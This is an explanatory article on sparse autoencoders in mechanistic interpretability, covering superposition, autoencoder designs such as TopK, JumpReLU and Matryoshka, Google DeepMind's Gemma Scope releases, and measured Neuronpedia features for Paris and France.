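# Sparse Autoencoder Features: How a Language Model's Activation Is Split into Named Directions, with Paris as the Example

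## What does it mean for a concept such as Paris to be a direction in a model's activations?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them directly. The autoencoder rewrites them as a sum of a few components called features, and researchers then try to work out what each feature represents and name it. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it.

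Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a post announcing more than 400 free sparse autoencoders for two of the company's open models, illustrates the idea with a model recalling that the City of Light is Paris. In the picture, French-related concepts are present in the model's activations and unrelated ones are not. Google DeepMind labels the picture "a stylised representation", and the caption gives no layer or strengths, so it shows the kind of result researchers hope for rather than a measurement. The post also includes a measured example, in which words are shaded by how strongly a feature learned by one of the autoencoders fired on them. They include "hot" in "hot cakes" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", so the feature apparently relates to idioms. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a later explainer from Google, uses an illustration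 like the Paris one, in which a model answering a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream* might draw on Shakespeare, literature and nature.

### From text to arrows

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Such a list is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the pictures show only two.

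In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step out, leaving aside a rescaling that complicates the algebra more than the idea:

vector after the layer = vector before it + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

Attention mainly carries information from one token's position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and often seems to be where the model retrieves facts. Each adds its output to the token's vector, so after ten layers the vector is its starting value plus twenty additions. This running total is called the residual stream, and every layer takes it as input. After "The City of Light is", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "is". Information about the city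 from earlier layers must therefore be added to that vector to affect the prediction.

A dot product measures how much of a direction an activation contains. It multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A direction is a vector of length one, such as (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4). Its dot product with that direction is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, the activation's full length, because the two vectors point the same way. With (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the activation, the result is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. With (1, 0) it is 3, the activation's first number. A negative result would mean that the activation points partly the opposite way. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. If a direction stood for furriness, a large dot product with it would mean that the model, at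 that layer, represents its input as strongly involving fur.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that any direction means anything. That many of them do is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give each concept its own direction, and treat the activation as a sum:

activation ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …

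The directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the same for every text, and only the strengths s₁, s₂ and so on change from token to token. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a fuller version, which adds a vector that is the same for every input and assumes the directions are nearly perpendicular. If the hypothesis held for Paris, the vector at "is" might have a large strength for a France direction, a smaller one for a capital-city direction, and zero for the direction of an unrelated concept such as omelettes.

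Determining that a text is about Paris may take many layers of complicated computation. The claim is only that the model then records the result linearly, by adding a fixed vector scaled up or down as needed. Elhage and colleagues offer a reason why a network might do this. A neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a dot product, so it can read a concept stored along a direction in a single step. Extracting a concept stored nonlinearly would take several layers.

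It is less clear how much of a model the hypothesis covers. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they describe only some. The weak version has decent support, because simple classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and pushing an activation along certain directions changes what the model writes in the expected way. The strong version has counterexamples. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe work in which days of the week, months and years lie on circles in a plane, so no single direction captures them, and intervening on that plane changes the model's answers. Even that case is contested, since several correlated concepts that each have one direction can also form a circle when compressed together. *The Linear Representation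 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. Anyone who claims that Paris is a direction in a particular model therefore needs evidence about Paris in that model.

### Paris minus France plus Italy

The early evidence came from word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, which a small network learns by predicting the words that tend to appear nearby. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Tomas Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for France from the vector for Paris, which should leave the direction from a country to its capital. When they added the result to the vector for Italy, the nearest word was Rome. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that Madrid minus Spain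 plus France led to Paris.

By exact match, only about 60 per cent of the examples in the Rome table were right. Adding the difference between sushi and Japan to Germany gave bratwurst, but adding it to France gave tapas. Mikolov and colleagues also excluded the words in the sum when they searched for the nearest word. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, left them in, and in 93 per cent of cases the nearest word was the starting word, the one to which the difference was added. Paris minus France plus Italy, for example, usually lands nearest to Italy. Rome may then win the restricted search partly because it was already close to Italy. For plural nouns, Linzen got 70 per cent right by ignoring the difference and picking the starting word's nearest neighbour.

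That weakens the test, but it leaves open whether the arrows exist. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) uses a better method. If countries occupy one region of the space and cities another, any arrow from a country to a city will point roughly the same way, even one from France to Beijing. The paper therefore checks whether the arrows between true pairs, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing, are more nearly parallel than arrows between mismatched countries and capitals. For several standard sets of word vectors, true pairs were more parallel across the relations tested, although the grouping into regions may account for part of the earlier success. The regularity is therefore real but weaker than the famous sums suggest. It also concerns fixed vectors, one per word, whereas a language model's activation for "Paris" depends on the sentence around it.

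### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

Concept directions would be easiest to interpret if they were the axes of the space, because each number in the activation would then stand for one concept. There is some reason to expect this in an MLP layer, where the numbers are the outputs of neurons. Each neuron's value goes through a nonlinear function separately from the others, which makes the axes special. There is no such reason in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get a model that computes exactly the same thing with different numbers.

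Even where the axes are special, they mostly don't correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron, in a small language model trained for the paper, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and we learn very little about what the model is representing from knowing that one is active.

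The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a model holds more concepts than its activations have dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions. But the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, as Elhage and colleagues note, so a model that tolerates a little overlap can represent far more concepts. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, the activation's dot product with another concept's direction is no longer exactly zero.

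Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Here they represent Paris (1, 0), relativity (−0.5, 0.87) and eggs (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. The last column of the table shows the readings after a ReLU, a common nonlinear step in neural networks that replaces negative values with zero.

| Present, each at strength 1 | Sum of the arrows | Readings for Paris, relativity, eggs | After the ReLU |
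|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Paris and relativity | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In this example, three concepts share two dimensions. When only one concept is present, the reading is perfect. When two are present, the reading shows the right two at half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel, and no method could tell the result from an input with none of them. The example also produces polysemantic neurons. The first number in the vector is 1 for Paris and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three.

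Whether sharing a dimension reduces error depends on how often the concepts are present together. In an even smaller case from Shi and colleagues, two concepts share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. A network that stores only one concept and always reads the other as absent has an expected squared error of p. A network that stores both makes errors only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It then gets both wrong, so its expected squared error is 2p². Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. If each concept is present one time in a hundred, the error is fifty times smaller.

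Networks can learn this arrangement on their own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial concepts, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were always present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

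### A hypothesis in dispute

In those experiments the researchers chose the concepts themselves. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, so they can't be counted and compared with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

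Superposition was mainly meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but these have other possible causes. The simplest is rotation: if two concepts lie on perpendicular directions, each 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. Training can also favour polysemantic neurons without superposition, because they can lower the prediction loss. Bricken and colleagues tried to build models in which superposition could not occur, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of context, each followed by a different next word. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for one kind of context, but ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two.

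Some of the mixing may come from spelling. A neuron that fires in passages about lenders and about riversides may be responding to the word "bank" rather than combining two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two possibilities in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that the same word with different meanings consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. Barez and colleagues also cite some recent work that finds the neurons of MLP layers more interpretable than commonly thought. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

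If superposition turns out to be rare, the linear representation hypothesis could still be true, because concepts can be directions without outnumbering the dimensions. But there would be less support for the usual reason for giving a sparse autoencoder many more directions than the activation has numbers.

### Few concepts at a time

When there are more directions than numbers in the vector, the same vector can be written as more than one sum of directions. In the triangle above, the vector (1, 0) is one unit of Paris. It is also two units of Paris plus one of relativity and one of eggs, because one unit of all three adds up to zero. The vector alone doesn't determine which sum is right, so choosing one requires an assumption about how many concepts are likely to be present.

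Google DeepMind estimates that a language model can probably detect millions or even billions of concepts, and assumes that any one activation mixes only a few of them. The mix will include relativity when a model answers a question about Einstein and eggs when it writes about omelettes, but it probably won't include relativity when the subject is omelettes. On that assumption, the one-unit account of (1, 0) is preferred because it needs one concept, while the other needs three. Compressed sensing shows that this preference for fewer concepts can often recover a long list of strengths from a much shorter list of numbers, provided that nearly all the strengths are zero and the directions are suitably spread. A sparse autoencoder looks for sums of only a few concepts, using two learned parts, an encoder and a decoder.

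Researchers hope that the directions a sparse autoencoder learns are the concepts the language model itself uses. Those concepts, if they exist, are the underlying features, and a learned direction is at best an estimate of one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the underlying features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and their sum explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. These results fit the assumption that the model uses only a few concepts at a time, but they cannot confirm it, because the training procedure penalised feature activity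 and so pushed the autoencoders to use few features even if the model was using many concepts.

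## How does a sparse autoencoder break an activation into a few features?

A sparse autoencoder works in two steps. Its encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. Its decoder multiplies the direction of each remaining feature by its strength and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activation. Google DeepMind writes the two steps as follows, with x for the activation:

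f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc is a grid of numbers with one row for each feature. Multiplying it by the activation x gives each feature a score, which is the dot product of that feature's row with x. The bias b_enc raises or lowers each score by a fixed amount, and the function σ replaces low scores with zero. In the simplest design, σ is a ReLU, which sets only negative scores to zero. The result, f(x), is the list of feature strengths.

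Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The bias b_dec is the same vector for every input, a kind of central point from which the features are measured. The reconstruction, x̂, is b_dec plus the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. This sum has the same form as the one in the linear representation hypothesis, except that the autoencoder has learned the directions.

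Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. With so many features, finding the sum that uses the fewest is a hard search problem. Some slower algorithms search more thoroughly than a single multiplication can, and Bricken and colleagues tried several before settling on the autoencoder, which can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a thorough search might find features that the language model itself can't extract, since its MLP layers are built much like the encoder. This similarity suggests that the encoder is about as good at extracting features as the model, though it doesn't show that the two extract the same ones.

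### An invented example

Real activations are too long to check by hand, so this example uses made-up numbers. Each activation has three numbers, the dictionary has five features, and both biases are zero.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder row | Score for "City of Light" (8, 4, 3) | Score for omelettes (0, −2.4, −3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.75, 0) | 5 | 1.8 |
| France | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.25, 0) | 5 | −3 |
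| French language | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | −3.2 |
| Omelettes | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −4.8 | 4 |
| Relativity | (−0.8, 0, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0, −0.6) | −8.2 | 1.92 |

Suppose that when the model reads "The City of Light is", its activation contains the Eiffel Tower at strength 5, France at 5 and the French language at 3. Adding these up gives the activation:

5 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (8, 4, 3)

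The encoder receives only (8, 4, 3) and has to recover the strengths. Taking the dot product with each direction gives 8 for both the Eiffel Tower and France, although each has a strength of 5. The two directions have a dot product of 0.6 with each other, so 5 units of either one add 3 to the reading of the other.

The encoder can correct for this because its rows need not equal the directions. The Eiffel Tower's row, (1, −0.75, 0), has a dot product of 1 with the Eiffel Tower direction and 0 with the France direction, so France doesn't affect its score, which is 8 − 3 = 5. The France row gives 1.25 × 4 = 5, and the row for the French language gives 3. Omelettes and relativity have negative scores, which the ReLU sets to zero. The decoder then adds the three remaining features and gets (8, 4, 3) exactly.

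An activation that contains only omelettes, at strength 4, is (0, −2.4, −3.2). The omelettes feature correctly reads 4, but the Eiffel Tower reads 1.8 and relativity reads 1.92. The last two readings are false, but the ReLU keeps them because they are positive. They occur because there are too few dimensions. In three dimensions, requiring the Eiffel Tower's row to give zero for both France and the French language already fixes the row's direction. The row can't also give zero for omelettes, and its reading rises by 0.45 for each unit of them.

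Someone reading this list of features would think that a text about omelettes was also slightly about the Eiffel Tower. The reconstruction is also worse, at about (0.26, −2.4, −4.35), with a squared error of 1.4.

### What the training rewards

In the example the rows and directions were chosen by hand. A real autoencoder starts from random directions and improves them by reducing a loss, which has two parts:

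loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The penalty increases as more features become active or as they become stronger, and the number λ sets the penalty's weight.

Both parts are necessary. Without the penalty, the network could reproduce its input without separating it into meaningful features, as Shu, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In the three-dimensional example, six features, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis, would reproduce every activation perfectly, but their strengths would only repeat the original numbers, which nobody could interpret. If λ is too high, the autoencoder drops information.

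A low loss doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an unlimited dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, but we would learn nothing from it about the structure of the activations.

The loss does not specify any concepts, such as France or omelettes. Google DeepMind stresses that its researchers never tell the autoencoder which features to look for, so it can find structure they did not predict. As a result, a concept gets its own feature only if this helps to reduce the loss, and every feature starts unnamed.

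For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind ran its Gemma 2 models on text similar to their predecessor's training data, saved the activations and shuffled them. Each feature started with a random direction of length one and an identical encoder row. At every training step, the autoencoder encoded and decoded 4,096 activations, and the training program adjusted all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The program then rescaled the directions to length one but let the encoder rows change independently, because features with overlapping directions, such as the Eiffel Tower and France, need encoder rows that differ from their directions. The penalty weight λ rose from zero to its full value over the first 10,000 steps. The smallest dictionaries trained on 4 billion tokens, or about a million steps.

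Some features stop firing during training. A feature that never fires has no effect on the reconstruction, so training cannot improve it and it stays dead. Gao and colleagues note that only about 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues instead started each encoder row equal to its feature's direction, as Google DeepMind did later, and added a loss term that makes dead features help to explain the remaining error. With these measures, only 7 per cent of features died in a dictionary of 16 million, whereas up to 90 per cent died without them.

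### ReLU with an L1 penalty

To keep the number of active features small, Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths. For the City of Light activation, it is 5 + 5 + 3 = 13. They didn't penalize the number of active features directly because training works by following slopes. That number, called L0, is 3 here, and it stays at 3 as a strength falls from 5 to 0.01, then drops by one when the strength reaches zero, so it has no slope to follow. L1 falls smoothly as any of the strengths falls.

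If the autoencoder halved every strength and doubled the length of every direction, this penalty would be half as large, but the reconstruction would be the same. Fixing the directions at length one prevents this.

A more serious fault is shrinkage, in which the autoencoder makes the strengths too low. Suppose that only one feature is present, with true strength a, and the autoencoder assigns it strength s. The loss is (a − s)² + λs, which is lowest when s = a − λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the case where a and λ are both 1, so s is ½. With the same λ, the omelettes feature would have a strength of 3.5 instead of 4. The loss would be 0.25 + 3.5 = 3.75, compared with 4 for the correct strength.

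The encoder has to determine which features are present and how strong they are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the L1 penalty is needed to select the features but distorts their strengths. Their Gated autoencoder therefore uses a gate to switch each feature on or off and a separate calculation to set its strength, and it applies the penalty only to the gate. In typical settings, it needed half as many active features as a standard sparse autoencoder for a comparable reconstruction.

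Rajamanoharan and colleagues achieved only a small part of that gain when they froze an ordinary autoencoder's directions and corrected just the strengths. The L1 penalty had apparently led the autoencoder to learn worse directions as well.

### Keeping the largest scores

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, dropped the penalty. Their TopK design keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, so nothing pushes the strengths down. Researchers can also set L0 directly instead of tuning λ to get the sparsity they want. For the same number of active features, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU with L1, and the advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. They used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens.

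The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, even though some tokens need more than others. In the invented example, k = 3 is right for the City of Light, but for omelettes it keeps the two false readings because they are among the three largest scores. Setting k = 1 would remove those readings, but it would also remove two of the City of Light's features.

A variant called BatchTopK, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), shares out the features across a whole batch of activations. To average K features per activation, it keeps the K × B largest scores in a batch of B activations, wherever they occur. With the two invented activations and an average of two features each, it would keep the four largest scores, 5, 5, 4 and 3, which gives the correct answer for both. After training, a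 fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that the result for one text doesn't depend on which other texts are in the batch.

### A threshold for each feature

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, learned during training. A score below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it stays unchanged. With a threshold of 2 for each feature in the invented example, the false readings of 1.8 and 1.92 become zero, omelettes still reads 4, and nothing changes for the City of Light.

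An ordinary ReLU could also remove the false readings if the encoder's biases were lower. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, explains that this is a poor solution because a lower bias also reduces the true scores. The table shows the strengths under each rule, in the order Eiffel Tower, France, French language, omelettes, relativity.

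| Rule | City of Light | Omelettes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct strengths | 5, 5, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0 |
| ReLU | 5, 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1.8, 0, 0, 4, 1.92 |
| ReLU with every bias lowered by 2 | 3, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| TopK with k = 3 | 5, 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1.8, 0, 0, 4, 1.92 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 2 | 5, 5, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0 |

The invented numbers make this look easier than it is, because the largest false score, 1.92, is well below the smallest true one, 3. The paper on Gated autoencoders considers a case where the scores overlap. The score varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the concept is absent, and around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU that cuts off at zero fires on half of the inputs that lack the concept. A threshold of 1 reduces this to about 16 per cent, but misses about 2 per cent of the inputs that have the concept.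 So a threshold can make false readings rarer but can't remove them all where the scores overlap, and a weak reading is less reliable than a strong one.

JumpReLU autoencoders use the L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active feature regardless of its strength and therefore causes no shrinkage. The penalty also gives the threshold a clear meaning. Leaving out a feature of strength s that doesn't overlap with the others adds s² to the squared error and removes λ from the penalty. This lowers the loss when s² is less than λ, so with λ = 4 the cutoff is a strength of 2.

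The missing slope is still a problem, because for any single activation the loss doesn't change as the threshold moves, except for a jump when the threshold passes the score. But averaged over many activations, the jumps blend into a smooth curve. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that curve's slope from the scores within a narrow window around the threshold, and use it to adjust the threshold.

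The designs were compared on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. For a given number of active features, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated autoencoders, and as accurately as TopK autoencoders or slightly more so. The features of all three were about equally interpretable in both human ratings and automated tests. Compared with Gated autoencoders, JumpReLU and TopK produced more features that fire on over 10 per cent of tokens. These features tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary of 131,000 features.

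An encoder with sudden jumps might also pick out things the language model can't use, because the model's own layers have no jumps of this kind. The Gated paper raises this possibility and finds no sign of it overall, but its tests did not check whether the model uses the features in its computation.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Sparsity can also distort the features' directions. Suppose that, in the invented example, the Eiffel Tower always appears with France, and always at the same strength. The autoencoder could then replace the Eiffel Tower's direction with one that points halfway between the two, (0.89, 0.45, 0). At strength 8.94, this direction gives (8, 4, 0), which covers both concepts. The autoencoder can now reconstruct the City of Light with two active features instead of three, still perfectly.

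The France feature has to be inactive whenever the Eiffel Tower appears, and the encoder row (−1, 2, 0) achieves this. Such an exception in a general feature is called feature absorption, and every sparsity rule described above encourages it. Bussmann and colleagues found a real case in a small model trained on children's stories, where a feature for female words stopped firing on the name "Lily" because a separate Lily feature fired instead.

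Their remedy is to train several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian Matryoshka dolls. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors. Early features have to be widely useful because they must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which can specialise.

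The invented example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains France and the French language, and the Eiffel Tower appears only in a larger one. If France fires at 5, the small dictionary reconstructs the City of Light as (3, 4, 3), with a squared error of 25. If France does not fire, the reconstruction is only (0, 0, 3) and the error rises to 80. Absorption still lets the full dictionary use one fewer active feature, but it increases the small one's error. The nesting discourages absorption only if the general feature comes in an earlier group than the specific one.

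Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption with features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. With an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It also used one feature per letter on average, while the BatchTopK autoencoder used three. However, its reconstructions explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and it took about 50 per cent longer to train.

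The improvement is large, but first letters are an unusually tidy set of concepts. The method also did well on broader tests, such as removing gender information from a profession classifier without damaging its other information. However, the method does not settle which features are right. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

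### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, is a set of more than 400 autoencoders that use the JumpReLU design. They have more than 30 million features in total, though Google DeepMind expects many of them to overlap. The autoencoders cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Each layer of the two smaller models has separate autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream.

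The dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to about a million. The smallest was trained on 4 billion tokens, the largest on 16 billion, and the others on 8 billion. The saved activations took up about 20 pebibytes of disk space, which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of the English Wikipedia.

A token has no single list of features, because each autoencoder produces its own. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, with autoencoders at three places in each layer and in at least two dictionary sizes at each place. That makes at least 252 lists for the same token. Google DeepMind also released versions with different levels of sparsity, which bring the total to more than 2,000 autoencoders. A measured version of the City of Light picture would therefore need a label giving the layer, place and dictionary it came from.

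Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced in December 2025, extends the project to the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers of each model also have a dictionary of a million features for the residual stream. *Gemma Scope 2* also covers the versions of these models that were trained further for chat.

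The new autoencoders combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes two further changes to the loss. One penalises the autoencoder when the number of active features is above or below a target, with targets between 10 and 150. The other penalises features that fire very often, and a strong version of it eliminated all those that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens. According to the announcement, Matryoshka training resolved certain flaws in the first release, but the technical paper lists as an open question whether it helps with feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one.

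Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe what the MLP does rather than what an activation contains. A crosscoder learns features that can span several layers.

Other groups have built similar collections, including Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, for other model families. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one for the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It uses Gemma Scope's encoder and decoder equations, and JumpReLU with a target number of active features.

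## What do measured features for Paris, France and the Eiffel Tower look like?

Researchers have published many features for Paris, France and the Eiffel Tower, each from a particular layer of a particular model. Nobody appears to have published a list of the features that fire on Google DeepMind's City of Light prompt, but researchers have traced how a model answers a similar question, about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

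### How to read a feature's page

Most of these features are on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features of open models. One is feature 16594 from layer 9 of Gemma 2 2B, labeled "the city of Paris". It belongs to a Matryoshka dictionary of about 32,000 features, of which about 40 are active on an average token. The label is only a language model's guess, and a second label on the same page doesn't mention Paris. The rest of the page gives evidence about what the feature does.

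The top examples are the passages on which a feature fires most strongly. Neuronpedia's page for a feature in layer 11 of Gemma 3 27B shows how people and language models interpret these examples, because it displays the labelling model's rough notes in place of a label. The feature fires most strongly on "ée", the last piece of "Musée", in passages about the Musée d'Orsay, the Musée Picasso and the Musée Matisse. The next token is usually "de", "d" or "du". The first explanation in the notes is that the feature responds to French museum names. The second is that it might respond only to the accent. The notes end partway through a third, which describes the pattern as French words ending in "ée".

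The page also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes. To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Each token has its own vector, and its logit is roughly the dot product of that vector with the final activation. Replacing the final activation with the feature's direction shows which tokens' scores the feature would raise if it reached the output unchanged. This calculation skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it is more informative for features near the end of the model. The scale varies between models, so a score of 1 on one page may not mean the same on another.

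The top token for feature 16594 is "Paris", with a score of 1.26. The list also includes "PARIS", the Spanish "París", and "ISIS", which scores 0.84, slightly more than "París". The score for "ISIS" could reflect news about the 2015 Paris attacks, which the Islamic State group claimed, or just the similar spelling. Spelling probably explains why "Parisi", an Italian surname, is on the list. The tenth token, "Kelas", is Indonesian for "class" and has no obvious connection with Paris.

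The page also shows that feature 16594 fires on about 0.002 per cent of tokens, or one in 50,000. The page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens. If the percentage comes from those passages, the feature fired on about 60 tokens.

### Narrow and broad features

The table compares this feature with six others from Neuronpedia.

| Feature | Model and layer | Label | Promoted tokens include | Share of tokens |
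|---|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | GPT-2 small, layer 3 | mentions of the city "Paris" | Hilton, ienne, Attacks | 0.013% |
| 13594 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 3 | references to the city of Paris | Paris, Пари, 巴黎 | 0.061% |
| 16594 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 9 | the city of Paris | Paris, ISIS, Parisi | 0.002% |
| 48467 | Gemma 3 27B, layer 31 | Paris and its landmarks | Paris, Parisian, Seine | 0.044% |
| 7606 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | mentions of the French language or culture | French, France, française | 0.028% |
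| 29028 | Gemma 3 27B, layer 31 | France, Paris, French things | France, フランス, Франция | 0.187% |
| 9775 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | references to locations in France | French, France, Frankreich | 0.562% |

Feature 29028, which Neuronpedia labels "France, Paris, French things", promotes the word for France in Latin, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Cyrillic script. It fires almost a hundred times as often as feature 16594. Some of this difference must come from what the features respond to, since far more text is about France than about Paris. But the models, dictionaries and texts also differ. The firing rate for 29028 comes from chatbot conversations, which may include a lot of travel advice, while the rate for 16594 comes from a general collection of documents.

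A fairer comparison is with feature 48467, "Paris and its landmarks", because Neuronpedia measured both features at the same layer of the same model and on the same conversations. The France feature fires about four times as often, even though it comes from a larger dictionary (about 262,000 features instead of 65,000) and larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features. They can still contain broad ones, and the larger dictionary here may also have a feature for Paris alone.

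A feature's label is a poor guide to its breadth. Features 13594 and 16594 come from the same model and have almost the same label, yet Neuronpedia's figure for 13594 is about thirty times as high on the same collection of documents. The two features belong to different layers and different dictionaries. Perhaps other features in 16594's dictionary cover most mentions of Paris, and 16594 covers only a few particular kinds of mention, but the promoted tokens aren't enough to confirm this.

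The broadest feature in the table is 9775, which fires on about one token in 180. Neuronpedia labels it "references to locations in France", but the tokens it promotes are words for France and French in several languages, not names of places in France. The label and the promoted tokens can differ because a feature can fire on the name of a village and make "French" more likely later in the sentence. The tokens it suppresses most are mainly old spellings such as "Houſe". Similar spellings appear on the pages of other French-related features, so they probably have little to do with French places.

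The French language also has a measured counterpart. Neuronpedia's feature 7606 fires on "mentions of the French language or culture", but it promotes "France" almost as strongly as "French". Another feature, from layer 24 of the same model, apparently responds to text that is itself written in French. This transcoder feature fires on 0.494 per cent of tokens. The tokens it promotes are mostly brackets and fragments of code, so Neuronpedia's label must depend on the top examples.

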